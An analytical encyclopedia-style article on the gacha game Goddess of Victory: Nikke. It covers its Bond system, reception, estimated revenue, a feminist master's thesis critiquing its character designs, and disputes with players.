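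The same essay defends the game by arguing that Shift Up intends players to feel uneasy. It cites Centi's personal story, in which the Commander gently questions her habit of following orders blindly. The game's story does supply every fact that the objection needs, and Rapi states several of them herself. But the essay quotes neither the script nor anyone at Shift Up on the purpose of the Bond system, and it concedes that most players take the bonus and move on. Van Randen finds the emotional connections in the Bond system superficial. Even if the unease is deliberate and makes the game more honest about the relationship, it doesn't make the relationship any more consensual.

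A better defence is the Commander's behaviour. In Fandom's account of Rapi's story, he buys food for the whole squad, helps with the carrying and asks whether she wants him to resign. She admits that part of her does, but she mostly wants him to stay. Although she is under orders, she has also taken the initiative to plan the day's conversations, to teach him how Nikkes differ from humans and to stop him from throwing his life away, as other Commanders have. In the main story, he has a rule against killing Nikkes and keeps it until Crow tricks him into believing that she has murdered his squad, and Rapi stops him just in time.

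His restraint gives the Nikkes a good reason to trust him, but it leaves all of his power in place. When he asks Rapi what she wants from him, she asks him never to change. Her answer is touching but also practical, because her safety depends on his staying the man he is. He depends on his soldiers too, and would die without them several times in chapters 4 to 7, but they cannot have him erased.

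The Bond system also hides whether a Nikke is free to leave, the distinction that matters most to the argument. The player wins over Scarlet, who can leave whenever she likes, with the same Advice and gifts that work on the Ark's soldiers, most of whom cannot leave.

The player has less freedom than the Commander's rank suggests. Van Randen does not count how often the dialogue offers only one reply, but her examples include important moments as well as jokes. When Anis asks the Commander to confirm that he does not think of Nikkes sexually, the only available answer is an ellipsis, which she takes as an admission. In the first personal episode of Trina, who looks after the Ark's trees, every prompt has a single response, including the one in which the Commander touches her. The player can skip the scene but cannot make him behave differently. The player also cannot choose to spare Marian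 in the first chapter, so neither the player nor Modernia knows what the Commander would have done if Marian had not helped him pull the trigger.

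## How players, critics and scholars received the game

Marian's death also drew some of the game's earliest praise. Pete Davison reviewed *Nikke* for the British site Rice Digital three days after its release in November 2022. He found an almost *Nier*-like melancholy in the story, ten months before the *Nier* crossover. He called killing Marian so early "a ballsy move", because Shift Up was sacrificing the money it could have made from her.

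Marian's death in the first chapter only postponed Shift Up's income from her, though Davison was right about the chapter as storytelling. The company later put her into the draw as Modernia, and again in the October 2026 update as Marian: Queen. According to 곽, that update also came with a Marian-themed stamp rally at a shopping mall in Seoul. One App Store reviewer, who has played since the first day, remembers how "heartbreaking" it was to watch Marian die. The reviewer's only complaint is bad luck in the draw, with one Modernia in 2,600 attempts.

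Other early writers paid more attention to the art. GamerBraves tried the beta, found "nothing too great about the story" and expected the animation to sell the game. Kento Iwase's play report, published on the Japanese site Game Watch the day before release, had a headline about not knowing where to look.

According to TV Tropes, gacha players had mocked the game for its advertising, and the launch was full of bugs, but Shift Up responded quickly to complaints. One player on Backloggd, a site where people log and rate games, expected nothing and found a "great story for a mobile game". PC Gamer's *I can't believe it, a gacha game has finally broken the curse* praises a four-lane rhythm minigame in *Nikke* after years of bad ones elsewhere.

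### What the game has earned

Two firms that estimate spending in phone app stores, Sensor Tower and AppMagic, have tracked *Nikke* since its launch.

| Period | Player spending | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| First month | over $70 million | Sensor Tower |
| November 2022 to May 2023 | over $400 million | Sensor Tower |
| First year | over $600 million | Sensor Tower |
| First year | $553 million | AppMagic |
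| Second year | $344 million | AppMagic |
| Launch to 15 February 2025 | over $1 billion | AppMagic |
| Launch to mid-May 2026 | over $1.3 billion | Sensor Tower |

The estimates are rough. Niche Gamer (2025) gives $106 million for the launch month, about 50% more than the usual figure, and AppMagic does not count the Windows version. Both firms' estimates still show a very large first year and a smaller, steady income since. By Sensor Tower's figures, players spent about $700 million in the two and a half years after the first anniversary, or roughly $280 million a year.

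The audience has also become less Japanese. Game World Observer reported that Japan supplied 60 percent of first-year spending. Inven Global's *Cumulative Revenue Nears ₩2 Trillion! 'NIKKE' Remains a Powerhouse at 3.5 Years* put Japan's share of the lifetime total at 48.3 percent by May 2026, with South Korea at 19 percent and the United States at 17.3 percent. These figures imply that Japan's share of spending after the first year was under 40 percent.

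Press reports put downloads at more than 25 million before the Windows release in February 2023, but Sensor Tower's total in May 2026 was about 20 million. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures must measure different things.

Shift Up's accounts show smaller sums, because the app stores and the publisher take their shares first. In the second quarter of 2026, *Nikke* brought the studio 43.3 billion won, almost a third more than in the first quarter (곽, 2026, *시프트업, 2분기 영업익 281억원…전년 比 58.8%↓*). In the third quarter, its sales fell to 35.3 billion won, or about $24 million, 20.6 percent less than a year earlier. Sales fell in every region and a weak dollar made the drop worse, according to 정 (2026, *시프트업, 3분기 영업익 207억원…"스텔라 블레이드 스위치2 판매 기대치 부합*). Shift Up still made an operating profit of 20.7 billion won that quarter, but currency losses helped turn it into a net loss of 25.5 billion.

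Shift Up's shares fell by more than 10 percent the next morning, according to 임 (2026), in *[특징주] 시프트업 10% 급락⋯신작 공백에 3분기 영업익 반토막*. The company is still very profitable, and kept 47 percent of its revenue as operating profit over the first nine months of the year, according to 박 (2026), in *R&D 535억 쓰고도 영업이익률 47%···시프트업, 차기작 준비 '순항'*. But it depends heavily on one game, since *Nikke* supplied about 75 percent of third-quarter revenue and the studio's next big title has no announced release date.

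### Why it sold

In February 2023 the trade site PocketGamer.biz attributed much of the game's success to an "excess of fanservice", meaning sexualised art made to please fans, and thought the unusual gacha might have helped too. Automaton West's *Shift Up’s jiggle physics shooter Goddess of Victory* gives more credit to the gacha, which it considers generous, and to the goodwill Shift Up earned by looking after its players.

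The combat is a less likely cause of the game's success. Naavik, a games consultancy, analyzed the game in its first year and concluded that the shooting has little effect on the experience, because strict damage calculations leave the player few ways to influence a fight. It compared *Nikke* to *Attack on Time*, an idle game that had attracted little attention the year before.

In *Goddess of Victory Nikke's dev team tell all*, a Pocket Gamer interview from November 2026, Shift Up's developers instead credited the story, which they said "has played the biggest part in its success", and added that they had been lucky with the timing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and before release the producer, Kim, had given sex appeal as the reason for the full-sized battle figures. But the studio is also spending money on the story, and told investors that it would strengthen the game's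 narrative presentation before the fifth anniversary.

Players spent over $70 million in the game's first month, when most could have seen only a small part of the story, so the story cannot explain much of that early revenue. It could explain why players stayed, but revenue is poor evidence for that because Shift Up usually releases new characters alongside new chapters and events.

The April 2026 update comes closest to separating the effect of new story on spending from that of new characters. According to Inven Global, daily revenue rose by about 140 percent when an idol-themed story about Anis was released alongside new characters. About a week later, a promotion for a new version of Neon began, and daily revenue rose to roughly double its opening-day level. The second rise suggests that new characters drive short-term spending more than new story does. But Neon has been in the Commander's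 squad since the early chapters, so players who paid for her presumably already had some attachment to her.

In *'승리의여신: 니케' 4년째 흥행 지속...시프트업 차기작 공백 채운다*, 문 (2026) reported that the summer update combined swimsuit versions of two characters with a fully voiced event story and a minigame, and that *Nikke* topped sales charts in both South Korea and Japan within a week. The art probably brought most players in. The story then gave them reasons to want a particular woman, which matters commercially because a gacha game makes its money from players who want specific characters.

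How generous the gacha is depends on what a player wants from it. *Critical Play*, a Mechanics of Magic essay on games of chance, criticizes *Nikke* for giving players currency through quests and then draining it with limited-time promotions. It argues that players feel pressure to spend during a promotion because the promoted characters later move into the ordinary draw, where they are much harder to get. It contrasts this with *Hades*, where chance varies each attempt but never locks anyone out of the main content.

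The fourth anniversary shows how both descriptions can be true. Shift Up gave away up to 259 draws and a way to get one of the three new Pilgrims. A player who could spend all of those draws on Special Recruit would be guaranteed one of the other two, which takes 200 tickets. Getting the third as well would take luck, savings or money.

### The Leiden thesis

Van Randen's master's thesis of July 2025 is the most detailed academic criticism of the game among the works discussed here. She examines whether a game with an almost entirely female cast empowers women or reinforces stereotypes. She used content analysis, closely reading the character art, dialogue and game systems, and drew on her own experience of playing. She listed the 147 playable characters in a spreadsheet by rarity (125 SSR, 14 SR and 8 R) and added fans' rankings of their strength. Sixteen of the SSR characters came from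 crossovers with other series.

Van Randen draws her theory mainly from three feminist scholars. Judith Butler described gender as something people perform, Donna Haraway used the cyborg to question the line between natural and artificial, and Laura Mulvey argued that films present women for a male viewer's pleasure. Van Randen also borrows the idea of benevolent sexism, which rewards women for being gentle and dependent. She argues that Shift Up has built the Nikkes to perform it, although they do not experience it.

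She sorts the characters into three types:

- The "cute moe fighter" has a childlike look meant to make the player feel protective. ("Moe" is the Japanese fan term for that affection.) Liter is the main example.
- The "suggestive teenager" looks older but still youthful, and van Randen criticises the way these designs mix youth with sex appeal.
- The "promiscuous waifu" is an adult fantasy partner, from the slang word for a fictional wife. Red Hood and Mihara belong here.

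Van Randen gives the designs some credit, noting that Red Hood reverses the fairy tale by becoming the hunter and that Cinderella has no prince to save her. Van Randen also accepts that the women are powerful in battle, but objects that the game always ties their strength to being desirable, so that a woman's usefulness and her appeal to the player rise together.

Her best evidence is that character design varies with rarity. R characters tend to wear plainer and more realistic military gear, while SSR characters are stronger and more sexualised. The pattern is plausible, since a studio has most reason to make its most expensive characters attractive. But the chapter relies on pictured examples and gives no counts, and there are only eight R characters to compare with 125 SSRs. Liter, an SSR near the top of the fan rankings, also fits the pattern poorly because she wears a tool belt and work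 clothes.

The thesis then compares the personal stories of Trina and Liter. Trina's has suggestive scenes in almost every episode, mostly because she likes to undress to feel closer to nature. Liter's has none and deals with her views on life and death. Van Randen attributes the difference to character type, with the game selling Trina through her body and Liter through the protectiveness she inspires.

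This reading is hard to disprove. If a suggestive scene is taken as evidence that the game is selling a woman's body, and a serious one as evidence that it is selling sympathy for her, no personal story could count against the argument. Comparing many stories across the three types would be a better test. If suggestive scenes followed type closely, her case would be much stronger than two examples can make it.

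Van Randen concludes that the story reinforces control over its heroines without trying to challenge it. She calls Nikkes "nothing more than Barbie dolls" and worries that gacha games normalize the sale of submissive femininity, much as they have normalized random draws.

She acknowledges that the thesis covers only one game, that her judgments of what is sexualised are partly subjective, and that content analysis can miss what players experience. She interviewed no players. The fan rankings do not fill that gap because they measure strength in battle, and someone who only wants to win would choose the same SSR characters whatever they looked like. Most of the main-story dialogue she discusses comes from roughly the first seven chapters of a story that now has 50.

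### The case for the writing

People who admire the game's writing seldom deny that the game sells sex appeal. *Leading the charge*, an essay on what makes the Nikkes compelling, accepts that the game is what its marketing promised but argues that there is much more to it. The game's director told Pocket Tactics that players jokingly compare it to *Avengers: Infinity War* because so many Nikkes contribute to one story. Players who have followed the Nikkes for years may care about them for reasons that an analysis of their costumes would miss.

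A better reply to van Randen is that she treats what the story depicts as what it approves of. In her conclusion, she calls Pilgrims a "necessary evil" and says the game presents women outside the system of control as dangerous. That is the Ark's view, and the plot mostly contradicts it. Pilgrims are among humanity's best allies, and the device that keeps ordinary Nikkes obedient also lets the Raptures take them over. The Commander thinks Nikkes deserve rights, and the story encourages the player to agree with him. The App Store reviewer also read the story this way, and valued how Marian's fate drove the Commander to defend Nikkes.

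The defenders have the stronger argument on this point, but they say much less about how the game sells its characters. In the Pocket Gamer interview, the developers explained that a company's Nikke should show her personality at a glance, whereas a Pilgrim should leave "a striking, flamboyant impression" and have more intricate details. This only partly supports van Randen's point about rarity, because a flamboyant design is not necessarily a sexualised one. But Shift Up does deliberately give its most eye-catching designs to the Pilgrims, who are free women in the story and the hardest characters to get.

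### Disputes with players

Players' quarrels with the companies have mostly been about other things. In late 2022 they accused Tencent of censorship because a costume was less revealing than in the beta. Some blamed Chinese law, although the game was not yet available in China.

In January 2023 an official Thai advertisement showed a player ogling Anis, Rapi and Marian and fantasising about women dressed as them. Thai fans resented this portrayal of players, and Tencent withdrew the advertisement and apologised. Other fans, still angry about the costume, then objected to the withdrawal because they thought the advertisement was honest about why some people play. Both groups argued about how the company treated players and said little about the treatment of the women.

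The game's release in mainland China in May 2025 caused a third dispute. Players elsewhere discovered that the Chinese version had improvements they had been requesting since launch, and they left many negative reviews. The most harmful incident came in October 2026, when attackers compromised the game's Windows launcher and used the copies on players' computers to steal browser passwords, cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

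### Dororong and the adaptations

Shift Up and fans have had friendlier relations over Dororong, or Doro, a fan's comic version of the Pilgrim Dorothy. She spread as an internet meme and became the game's unofficial mascot. Shift Up then acquired the character, filed for a trademark in 2025 and began using her in its own products.

*Nikke* now has figures, music, pop-up shops and trading cards, and an orchestral concert will follow in 2027. Such products are a small but growing part of the studio's business. Its revenue outside its two main games, mostly royalties, reached about 5 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, up almost half from a year earlier. A series of animated shorts, *Outpost: Off-Duty Tales*, began in May 2026 with an episode about the Counters, followed by one about Marian in June. In October, the Japanese magazine Dengeki Maoh announced a manga about the Goddess Squad,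 to start that winter.
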